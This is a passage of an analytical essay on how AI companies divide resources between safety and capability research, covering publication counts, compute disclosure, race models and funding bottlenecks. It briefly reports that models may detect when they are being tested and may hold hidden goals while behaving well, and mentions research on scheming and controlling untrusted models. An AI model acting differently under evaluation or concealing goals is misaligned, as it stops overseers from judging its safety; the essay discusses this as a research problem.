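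Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling overall. This is much faster than the technical safety field as a whole, which has grown by 21 percent a year. The team's share of the company's staff increased only if the team grew faster than the company.

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are listed companies and publish their research and development spending, but each total covers the whole group, including Google's search engine and Meta's virtual reality headsets. Even the cost of AI research is hard to separate from these totals, and safety research would be a small part of that cost. Outsiders depend even more on what xAI, which makes the Grok models, chooses to disclose.

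For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks companies about their practices and has experts grade them on matters such as governance and risk assessment. The grades can help readers compare how careful the companies are, but they don't measure the share of compute or staff each company gives to safety. A company could earn a good grade for its whistleblowing policy while giving its safety researchers very few chips.

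### Estimates from publications

If companies won't say how they divide their research between safety and capability, outsiders can try to infer the split from what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It leaves out Meta and xAI, among others, partly because they don't keep such well-organized collections of their research.

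The analyst collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (from 2023 on). A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, used each title to assign probabilities to three topics: safety, capabilities and other. The analyst rounded the safety probability to zero or one, so each publication counted as either safety or not, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share of its publications had changed over time.

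| Company | Publications | Estimated trend in the safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 59 | rising |
| Google DeepMind | 233 | rising slightly |
| Anthropic | 86 | falling clearly |

These results surprised the analyst because the AI safety community generally ranks Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The analyst concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

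The data are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. OpenAI published 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so one post shifts a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Rounding also adds noise, especially for mixed work. If Gemini gives a title a 45 percent chance of being about safety, 30 percent for capabilities and 25 percent for other topics, the publication is counted as not safety after rounding, even though safety is its most likely topic.

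The sample also misses many of Anthropic's safety publications because they appear only on its separate alignment research blog. One commenter used Claude to list fifteen of them, a large number relative to a sample of 86. If Anthropic has moved more of its safety writing to that blog over the years, the measured safety share would fall even if the research had not changed. The analyst accepted the criticism and suggested another possible cause, that the teams behind products such as Claude Code had started to publish more.

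The most serious objection would remain even with a complete list. Companies have good reason to publish safety research, which helps their reputation and which rivals can use without taking their customers. They have equally good reason to keep quiet about a method that makes models better or cheaper to train. Publications therefore make the safety share look too large. Suppose that safety accounts for a fraction $s$ of a company's projects, and that the company publishes a fraction $p_s$ of its safety projects and $p_c$ of its other projects. Then

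$$\text{safety share of publications} = \frac{s\,p_s}{s\,p_s + (1-s)\,p_c}.$$

If safety makes up 6 percent of a company's research projects and the company is ten times as likely to publish a safety project as any other, safety will make up 39 percent of its publications. A company that publishes less and less of its capability research will also seem to care more and more about safety, which could explain some of OpenAI's apparent improvement.

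Google DeepMind's share is also biased in the other direction, because the company does a lot of scientific work outside language models, which it can publish without helping competitors. These papers lower the safety share of its publications. The analyst thinks that Google DeepMind's share is still closer to its real division of researchers' time than the other two companies' shares are to theirs, because its index lists papers and not just blog posts. That may be right for the organisation as a whole, but the share doesn't show much about how the part that builds Gemini divides its work.

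Publication counts are a poor way to estimate how much of its resources a company devotes to safety, and only a little better for comparing companies. They are most useful for tracking one company over time, provided its publication policy stays the same.

### What a comparable disclosure would need

Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly and hopes other companies will do the same. It also concedes that the industry has no standard method, so companies could publish accurate numbers that can't be compared with each other.

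To make their safety shares comparable, companies would have to calculate them from the same total. Dean and Larsen give an example of a compute disclosure in which an imaginary company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research, 19 percent for serving customers, and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers (models that screen requests and answers for danger), while 7 percent is idle. The share of compute that goes to research is similar to Anthropic's. If all of the other research is safety research, the company could truthfully report a safety share of 4 percent of all compute, 6 percent of research compute, or 8 percent of all compute with the classifiers included.

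Companies would also have to measure compute in the same way. Chips differ a lot in processing power, and Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If a safety team got 6 percent of a company's chip-hours, but on old chips with a third of the power of everyone else's, its share of processing power would be only about 2 percent. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the hours and type of chip for every job, then weight the hours to make different chips comparable.

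The reporting period should be long enough to include both training runs and the time between them, and companies should fix it in advance. Otherwise, a company could choose a week just after a big run has ended. Reporting on a full year, or giving a figure for every week, would avoid this.

The companies would then need to use the same rule for classifying mixed research. They could also report mixed research separately, so readers could see how much the rule affects the safety share. For Anthropic, this would show whether that share could plausibly be 7 percent or 16 percent.

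Someone outside the company also has to check the numbers. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and wants them to monitor figures like these. This would be much better than a company reporting its own figures in a blog post. But Dean and Larsen argue that even their own basic design, with logs and an auditor, could fail if a company tried hard to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, auditors could detect a company secretly moving a fifth of its chips to capability research, but could not tell a safety share of 4 percent from one of 8 percent.

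An audit of chips may not be enough to measure safety research, and it would miss work that needs few chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time as one of several measures of how automation affects AI research. Companies could also report how much of that time goes to safety. For researchers who split their time, they would have to count only the hours spent on safety. They would also have to leave non-research staff out of the total, so that hiring more salespeople wouldn't lower the safety share.

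## Why capability research attracts more money

An AI company that makes its model better at writing code can charge customers for the improvement. If the same company makes a catastrophe a little less likely, everyone benefits, including its rivals and people who have never paid for an AI product, but the company can't charge them for it. Economists use the term "appropriability" for the extent to which innovators can keep the value of what they create, and it is much higher for capability research than for most safety research.

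Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons why an early lead also tends to keep earning money. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its next model, better internal models speed up its research, and customers find it a nuisance to replace an AI agent that has learned their habits. Capability research also spreads to rivals, who can read papers and hire staff, but a head start of a few months can be valuable even if everyone catches up eventually.

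The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incentives to prevent harm are weak when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims usually aren't the company's customers, and the paying customer may even want the images that a safeguard would block.

### Two companies and a shared risk

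Suppose two companies can each move some compute from serving customers to safety research. This costs a company 5 in lost sales. It also lowers a risk that both companies face, which is worth 3 to each of them. A company's own payoff is then:

| | The rival acts | The rival does not act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company acts | 1 | −2 |
| The company does not act | 3 | 0 |

If the rival acts, the company gets 1 by acting too and 3 by doing nothing. If the rival does nothing, the company loses 2 by acting and gets 0 by doing nothing. Either way, acting leaves the company 2 worse off. The rival faces the same payoffs, so neither acts and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both acted. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or misunderstands the danger.

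A binding agreement solves the problem if the penalty for breaking it is more than 2 and somebody can detect cheating. A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. Anthropic seems to see its own position in much this way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, says the company will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. In the example, it would accept the payoff of 1 for slowing down together but not the −2 for slowing down alone.

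Liability could give each company a reason to do safety work even if its rival does none. If a company that did no safety work had to pay its rival the 3 that the rival missed out on, doing the work would cost it 5 and benefit it by 6. Any payment above 2 would be enough. If each company's safety work also spared the public 100 in expected harm, liability for just 3 percent of that harm would be enough without any payment to the rival.

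Even an agreement between companies might not protect the public. If safety work cost 7 instead of 5, each company would lose 1 even if both acted, so they would agree to do nothing and the public would still lose 200.

Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that the race to AGI will stop only if companies bear the cost of a catastrophe themselves, and derives how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again. In practice, a court has to trace the harm to a company that can pay for it. A court can't collect more than the company is worth, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to enforce liability.

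Liability can also be too high. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist's incentives match society's when the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the total benefit it captures as profit. If customers gain 4 for every 1 of profit, the company captures a fifth of the benefit and should pay for a fifth of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious.

Adding companies can make the problem worse in two ways. First, the missed opportunity grows. If each company still values the reduction in risk at 3, acting alone still loses 2, but ten companies that all acted would get 25 each. Second, each company would prefer to be the one outside the agreement. Three companies that all acted would get 4 each, but one that quit while the other two carried on would get 6.

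Alternatively, the benefit might be 6 in total, however many companies share it. If there were only one company, it would spend 5 to gain 6 and need no agreement. With six companies, each would gain only 1 from its own safety work, so it would lose 4 by acting alone.

### Races with a winner

The example leaves out the fear of losing the market. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) builds a model around that fear, in which $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity.

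Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

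$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or take full precautions if $\mu$ is at least $en$. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If two teams hate losing to each other only half as much ($e = 0.5$), the chance of disaster drops to zero.

This is why some proposals try to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model and considers sharing the winner's prize. It also notes the important assumption that a disaster is equally bad for every firm. A company that expected to survive its rival's disaster would weigh the risks of the race differently.

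Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two teams with $e = 1$ know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because teams that learn they are closely matched cut corners on safety. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, since rivals may also learn that they are far apart and take fewer risks.

Precautions in this model only slow down the team that takes them. The model leaves out customers, budgets, and safety research that a rival could use, so it explains why a team might skip a test better than it explains why a company hires few safety researchers.

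*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to end in doom.

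When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why some executives ask for AI regulation while investing billions in AI, since a rule that binds everyone relieves them of the pressure to keep up.

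In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can increase safety as well as speed, but more dangerous when the number of firms exceeds a critical number. That number depends on the model's assumptions, so the result doesn't show whether today's handful of frontier developers is already too many. The model also has firms choose only once, whereas real companies can respond when a rival pulls ahead.

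Companies in these models rush because they bear only part of the danger and because they want to beat their rivals to the prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two motives. In his three-company scenario, a company agrees to a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 8.3 percent. If a rule bound all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough to justify the delay. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.3, and the danger that companies impose on each other accounts for 0.5. The remaining 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience for profit.

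Those numbers are less informative than they look, because Gan assumed that companies put half of their compute into capability research and then made the contest strong enough to produce that share. His breakdown also depends on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. At a 25 percent chance, it explains 44 percent, so neither force is negligible, at least in this model. Both figures are averages over the order in which he removes the two forces.

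The models differ on how rivals respond to a cautious company. In the two-company example, one company's restraint has no effect on the other's choice. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's scenario, when one company almost stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The company's sacrifice would be hard to justify to shareholders, though it achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

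### When competition does not reduce safety

Competition doesn't always lead companies to neglect safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take full precautions when skill matters enough compared with risk-taking. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

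Choi and colleagues find that competition can also make firms too slow. In their model, two firms decide whether to release a product now or test it first, and a release shows both firms whether the technology is safe. When the risk that it is unsafe is fairly low, the advantage of being first makes them release too early. At higher levels of risk, each firm prefers to learn from the other's release, so they release less than would maximise their joint profit. When the risk is higher still, neither firm releases, with or without competition. The model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. This assumption fits a faulty chatbot better than a model that has escaped its developer's control.

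According to Gan's summary, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a partly similar result. Two firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Competition therefore seems most dangerous when companies believe the risk is real but tolerable. If they disagree, the most optimistic company presumably sets the pace.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental evidence to the mathematical models. Participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind and when their opponent had just chosen it. Raising the risk to the participants themselves seemed to make them more careful, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. A game with small stakes is weak evidence of how companies make decisions,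 though they might plausibly copy a careless rival too.

### The safety work that sells

Some safety work makes money, because businesses will pay more for a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent figures and doesn't delete their files. Reliability matters particularly to Anthropic, because major customers could leave quickly if its models became unreliable. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts, according to The Indian Express.

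But customers could leave just as quickly for a more capable model. Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi attributes largely to its models being worse in practice than OpenAI's for a time. Revenue still grew by 45 percent in three months, and thezvi lists other possible causes of the slowdown, including data retention rules and the season. Even so, the slowdown suggests that customers pay close attention to what a model can do.

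Misuse filters contribute to sales less directly. Few customers would pay extra to stop strangers from getting help with a weapon, and a filter that blocks harmless requests annoys people. But a company whose model helped with an attack could face lawsuits and a scandal, and could have to fix the model. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

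Reputation alone can make caution more profitable than carelessness if careless companies get caught often. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market that companies divide in proportion to their speed, where a company caught cutting corners earns nothing. Suppose cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, giving it 60 percent of the market against a careful rival, and being careful costs a company 5 percent of the market's value. Two careful companies then earn 45 percent each, so in any one round caution is more profitable if the chance of getting caught is above 25 percent. That chance is high for failures like invented figures, which customers notice almost at once, but much lower for flaws that appear only in rare situations or in more capable models.

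Experts disagree about how strong this pressure is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant expected companies to release models even when they privately thought outsized harm was probable. The participant believed car and chemical companies had done the same. Another thought developers would want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash from the public and regulators. This participant suggested a jointly owned insurer through which companies could police each other. Both may be right, since a company can fear an industry-wide disaster and still hope somebody else will pay to prevent it.

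Regulation could make more safety work profitable, but much of it is still voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord has no penalties and, as Gan notes, sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. It may lead to more safety work, but companies still benefit from getting ahead of their competitors.

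Staff and founders who care about safety can also lead a company to spend more on it than profit alone would justify. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10 percent. A company that wants to keep such researchers has to give them useful work. Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters after the company goes public, and Anthropic warns investors that the founders' decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Their control protects safety spending only as long as they want it, and founders and staff who own shares also gain financially when the company does.

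Hardly any customers pay for some of the most important safety research, such as work on controlling future systems smarter than people and tests for hidden goals in a model that behaves well in everyday use. Customers can't easily tell whether a company does this work properly. Anthropic says in its prospectus that models may detect when the company is testing them, and that this seriously limits its ability to assess their safety. If the developer can't tell a safe model from one that merely passes the tests, a buyer can't either, and has no reason to pay more for the safe one.

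### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive AI talent and safety. The Indian Express adds that safety research competes with model development for skilled researchers, compute and money.

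Anthropic also wrote that it believes "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. This is consistent with its statement about unclear returns if the market rewards only some safety work. But prospectuses are hard to interpret, because lawyers list as many risks as they can to protect against later complaints from investors, while executives want the business to sound attractive. The statement about unclear returns deserves more weight because it doesn't help sell shares, though it too could be legal caution.

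AI companies have a substantial financial stake of their own in avoiding catastrophe. Anthropic may seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion. If a catastrophe would wipe that out, cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $2 billion to the owners, even if they care about nobody else. That is more than the roughly $710 million a year that Anthropic appears to spend on compute for safety research. So companies' failure to account for harm to others can't fully explain why they don't spend more on safety. Either management doubts that more safety research would reduce the risk by that much, or it thinks the money would add more to the company's value elsewhere. It may also believe that the danger comes mostly from other companies' models, which its own safety research can do little about unless those companies adopt it.

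Anthropic also justifies spending on capability by saying it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. This argument may have some merit, but it makes the choice between the two kinds of research easier than it should be, because almost any spending on capability can then count as spending on the mission. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu says investors are funding a race to more autonomous AI while Anthropic acknowledges that capability could outpace safety.

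### How much of this is structural

The economic argument implies that companies will do too little safety research, but not how much they will do. Some of the funding gap would remain even if every company paid for all the harm it caused, because training frontier models takes enormous amounts of compute and people get a lot of value from them. A ten-to-one ratio of capability to safety spending is therefore not, by itself, proof of a market failure.

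The shortage is probably temporary for safety work that customers can see. As businesses give AI agents more responsibility, mistakes become more expensive, and companies will spend more on reliability without anyone forcing them. In the two-company example, each company would do the safety work even if the other did not, provided the work also brought in more than 2 in extra sales.

The shortage looks structural for research whose benefits go mainly to rivals and the public. Growth doesn't remove the reason to let somebody else pay, and a more valuable prize makes the race more tempting. Requiring companies to spend more on safety helps less than one might hope. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75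 to about 54 percent, whereas a shared rule on capability research with the same safety share would bring it down to about 4 percent. The exact numbers depend on a speculative scenario that doesn't count customers' payments, which makes companies too willing to take compute away from customers. But it is plausible that safety money does less when the reward for speed stays the same.

Some safety research that now earns companies almost nothing could later bring in revenue. For example, if researchers found a way to show that a model has no hidden goals, and insurers and large customers trusted the result, companies could charge for that work.

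## What extra money buys in each kind of research

A company can predict fairly well how much better its next model will do on standard tests if it trains the model with ten times as much compute. If a foundation gives a safety organisation ten times as much money, the foundation can predict that the organisation will try to hire more people, but not what they will find out.

Both kinds of research need compute, researchers and access to models. Capability researchers at a frontier company get all three from their employer. Safety researchers at the same company have access to its models but compete for compute. Safety researchers outside these companies can rent chips and hire staff if they have the money, but they can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

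### Why returns on capability are easier to predict

Developers know roughly how much extra compute will improve a model because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline with more compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a study in which differences in compute explained 71 percent of the variation in how well models classified ImageNet photographs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar evidence for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Its figures imply that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score. Adding another 15 points requires another tenfold increase, so progress gets more expensive, but the relationship has held over many orders of magnitude.

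Much capability research is less predictable than this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and to training that didn't directly produce a public model. A scaling law predicts how a training method will improve with size, but not which experiment will lead to a better method. Still, when researchers do find a better method, they can show the improvement with test scores, and they soon learn whether customers will pay for the result.

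Safety researchers have plenty of numbers too, but it's often unclear what they mean. Suppose a team finds twice as many ways around a model's safeguards as it did last year. The team may have improved, or the safeguards may have become worse. If the team finds none, the model may be secure or the team may have missed something. There is no agreed way to score hidden goals in a model that behaves well in every test. A funder choosing between a better filter and a theory of how goals form in neural networks has no common measure for comparing them.

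### A simple production function

Economists often describe how inputs become output with an equation of this form:

$$\text{output} = A \times \text{compute}^{a} \times \text{labour}^{b}$$

Here $A$ stands for everything else that makes research productive, including good ideas and access to the right models. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are the elasticities of output with respect to compute and labour, so a 1 percent rise in compute alone raises output by about $a$ percent. With $a = 1/2$, doubling compute multiplies output by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

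Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6 percent of its research compute leaves 94 percent for everything else. The ratio of inputs is $94/6$, or about 16 to 1. With an elasticity of one half and all else equal, the ratio of outputs is only

$$\left(\frac{94}{6}\right)^{1/2} \approx 4.$$

This means that capability research, with 94 percent of the compute, produces four times what it would with 6 percent, and safety research, with 6 percent, produces a quarter of what it would with 94 percent. It doesn't mean that the company produces four times as much capability as safety, because the two have no common unit.

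"All else equal" is a strong assumption. If researchers were also split 6 to 94, and the elasticity for labour were 0.3, the output ratio would be about 9 to 1. Nobody has measured the elasticity for safety research. Gan treats it as unknown and looks for rules that would work reasonably well across several possible values.

The answer matters a great deal:

| Elasticity with respect to compute | Output ratio when compute is split 94 to 6 | Gain in safety output from doubling its compute |
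| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 1.5 to 1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 41% |
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 100% |

If the elasticity is low, a small safety budget does less harm than the input ratio suggests, and increasing it also helps less. People who want to move a lot of compute to safety research therefore can't assume both that the elasticity is low and that the present split is disastrous.

### What economists have estimated for capability research

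Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the elasticities for computer vision, using 136 experiments from a dataset covering 2012 to 2021. They measured compute directly and inferred human capital, meaning the researchers' skill and experience, from publication records. Their combined estimates were 0.15 to 0.18 for compute and 0.28 to 0.30 for human capital. Doubling compute would therefore speed up progress by 11 to 13 percent, and doubling both inputs by 34 to 39 percent. Human capital has no natural unit, so it's hard to say what doubling it would involve. The estimates also describe two narrow tasks in a period before chatbots.

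One reason for such low numbers is that research teams duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this stepping on toes and includes it in its model, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. By contrast, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a production function whose two elasticities add up to one, so doubling both compute and staff always doubles output. In the computer vision data, however, the two elasticities add up to less than a half.

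For language models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate a long-run return instead. They estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, meaning developers need a third of the compute to train an equally good model. Research inputs also grow about threefold a year, so one percent more input goes with about one percent more efficiency, a return of about 1. This is higher than the elasticities for computer vision partly because it includes the effect of earlier discoveries on later ones. The figure is rough, since companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. Another estimate in the same review has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make the return about 2.

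What extra money buys also depends on whether more chips can make up for missing researchers. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which companies increase their ratio of compute to researchers when the cost of researchers relative to compute rises by 1%. The production function above fixes it at 1. Compute can replace researchers fairly easily if the elasticity is well above 1, but extra compute is almost useless without more researchers if it is near 0.

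*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When Whitfill and Wu counted compute itself, they got 2.58. When they accounted for experiments near the frontier becoming more expensive as models grow, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

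These answers are nearly opposite, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies a ratio of about nine to one, though the two sources may define research and training differently. Economists are unlikely to settle the question soon for safety research when they can't settle it for companies that spend billions.

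### What $30 million pays for

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, is a useful case because it has published its plans for a large increase in funding. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it received the commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. It plans to:

- grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year
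- start a team that works on ways to verify developers' safety claims and on technical standards
- support at least 20 fellows a year
- hold three alignment workshops a year instead of two, along with hackathons and other events

FAR.AI doesn't give a cost for each item. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, 30 researchers would cost $9 million a year, so $30 million would cover them for a little over three years. Paying for the fellows, the events and the new team as well would presumably use up the money sooner.

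Most of this spending pays for people and their training. It's easy to check whether FAR.AI has hired them, but much harder to check what they achieve. FAR.AI aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, and its funders will have to decide for themselves what counts as one. To double its research staff and take on 20 fellows, FAR.AI also needs experienced supervisors, who are scarce.

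### Four bottlenecks

MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many said that even when an organisation has money, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops. For example, an organisation with five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors can have a staff of 20. Doubling its budget won't raise that limit until it finds more seniors or some of its juniors can supervise others.

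Because supervision is scarce, organisations look for people who need very little of it. They rely on references from researchers they trust, since a bad hire wastes a mentor's time as well as money. Three-month fellowships are often too short to show whether someone can work independently. AI tools may make the shortage worse for now, because experienced engineers notice when generated code is badly designed and juniors often don't. MATS Research describes its findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it benefits if people believe the field needs better training. But the finding also goes partly against its interests, because its own fellows are the juniors many organisations can't absorb.

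AI companies also compete for the same people. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while technical safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year. Companies can raise pay more easily. If researchers' salaries make up a third of the cost of developing a model, as one of those estimates suggests, raising them by half adds about 17 percent to the total. A nonprofit that spends 80 percent of its budget on salaries would need 40 percent more money to give the same raise. There is little public evidence on pay gaps, so it's hard to say how much grant money goes to matching company offers. A researcher who leaves for a company's safety team still does safety research, but outside organisations lose someone who could check that company's claims.

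Grantmakers' time is a third bottleneck. In *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, the Coefficient grantmaker writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. Renewing a grant to an established group takes relatively little work, but Coefficient increasingly wants to fund projects that don't exist yet. These take far more time per dollar because its staff must identify a gap, design an organisation to fill it and find a founder. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff time for this work. Hiring more grantmakers helps only up to a point, because inexperienced ones need managers too.

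*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* adds that donors are more willing to commit money when someone is available to find and vet projects. A shortage of grantmakers can therefore look like a shortage of money. Both posts encourage people to become grantmakers, and Coefficient was hiring at the time, which is a reason to discount "extremely" a little.

Extra money helps least with the fourth bottleneck, access. According to MATS Research, outsiders can't study how companies build safety measures into their products. An engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often must also check that it still follows instructions, writes good code and gets facts right, and only the company has the systems to do this. Companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. MATS Research suggests giving trainees shared computing clusters and large codebases to practise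 on. This would teach them useful skills, but it wouldn't let them examine a company's next model.

In the production function, a grant raises compute and labour, but lack of access keeps $A$ low. How much lack of access matters depends on the research. Outsiders can do mathematical theory without any access. They can also study the inner workings of small models or of models that anyone can download, but they can't find a flaw that appears only in an unreleased system.

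### How the mix of safety papers has changed

If funders and researchers prefer work with measurable results, published research should reflect that. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines whether safety research addresses racial harm, based on 69,290 papers that ten academic conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract, then to recheck the candidates and give each one a topic, which left 2,182 safety papers. A second model agreed on the broad topic for 85 percent of a sample of papers.

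The table shows each topic's share of the year's safety papers. The numbers of papers are calculated from the shares.

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability and understanding of models | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (about 417) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluation of threats | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 18% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |
| Other | 9% (3) | 7% (about 88) |

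Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. Its share of safety papers fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent because the rest of the field grew while the number of agent foundations papers hardly changed. Silva and Oduro note that the 2020 shares are unstable because there were only 34 safety papers that year, so each one counts for about three percentage points.

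The count leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. It also uses a narrow definition of safety. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier study had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27 percent that way. The low share of agent foundations seems to be real, though. The analyst who counted the field's staff in 2025 listed three active groups in that area with eight people in total, compared with more than 120 people at interpretability groups.

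The shift toward attacks and defences fits the suspicion that funding goes to research whose results are easy to measure. A researcher can report, for example, that a new attack succeeds in 80 percent of attempts and that a new defence cuts this to 5 percent, while a theorist may have nothing to report for years. About 94 percent of the safety papers use automated metrics, and only about 1 percent study people.

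But there are other explanations. Chatbots gave researchers something to attack and defend, and companies needed the results. Conference reviewers like numerical results, regardless of who funded the work. Interpretability is still the largest topic, even though its results are often hard to score. Without data on grants by topic, it's impossible to tell how much of the change comes from funders.

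More worryingly, only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with scheming and deception by models, controlling untrusted models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Companies and nonprofits publish much of their work on these subjects elsewhere, so this count is a poor estimate of all such research. But it does suggest that growth in academic safety research has mostly gone to other problems.

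### Money, people or ideas

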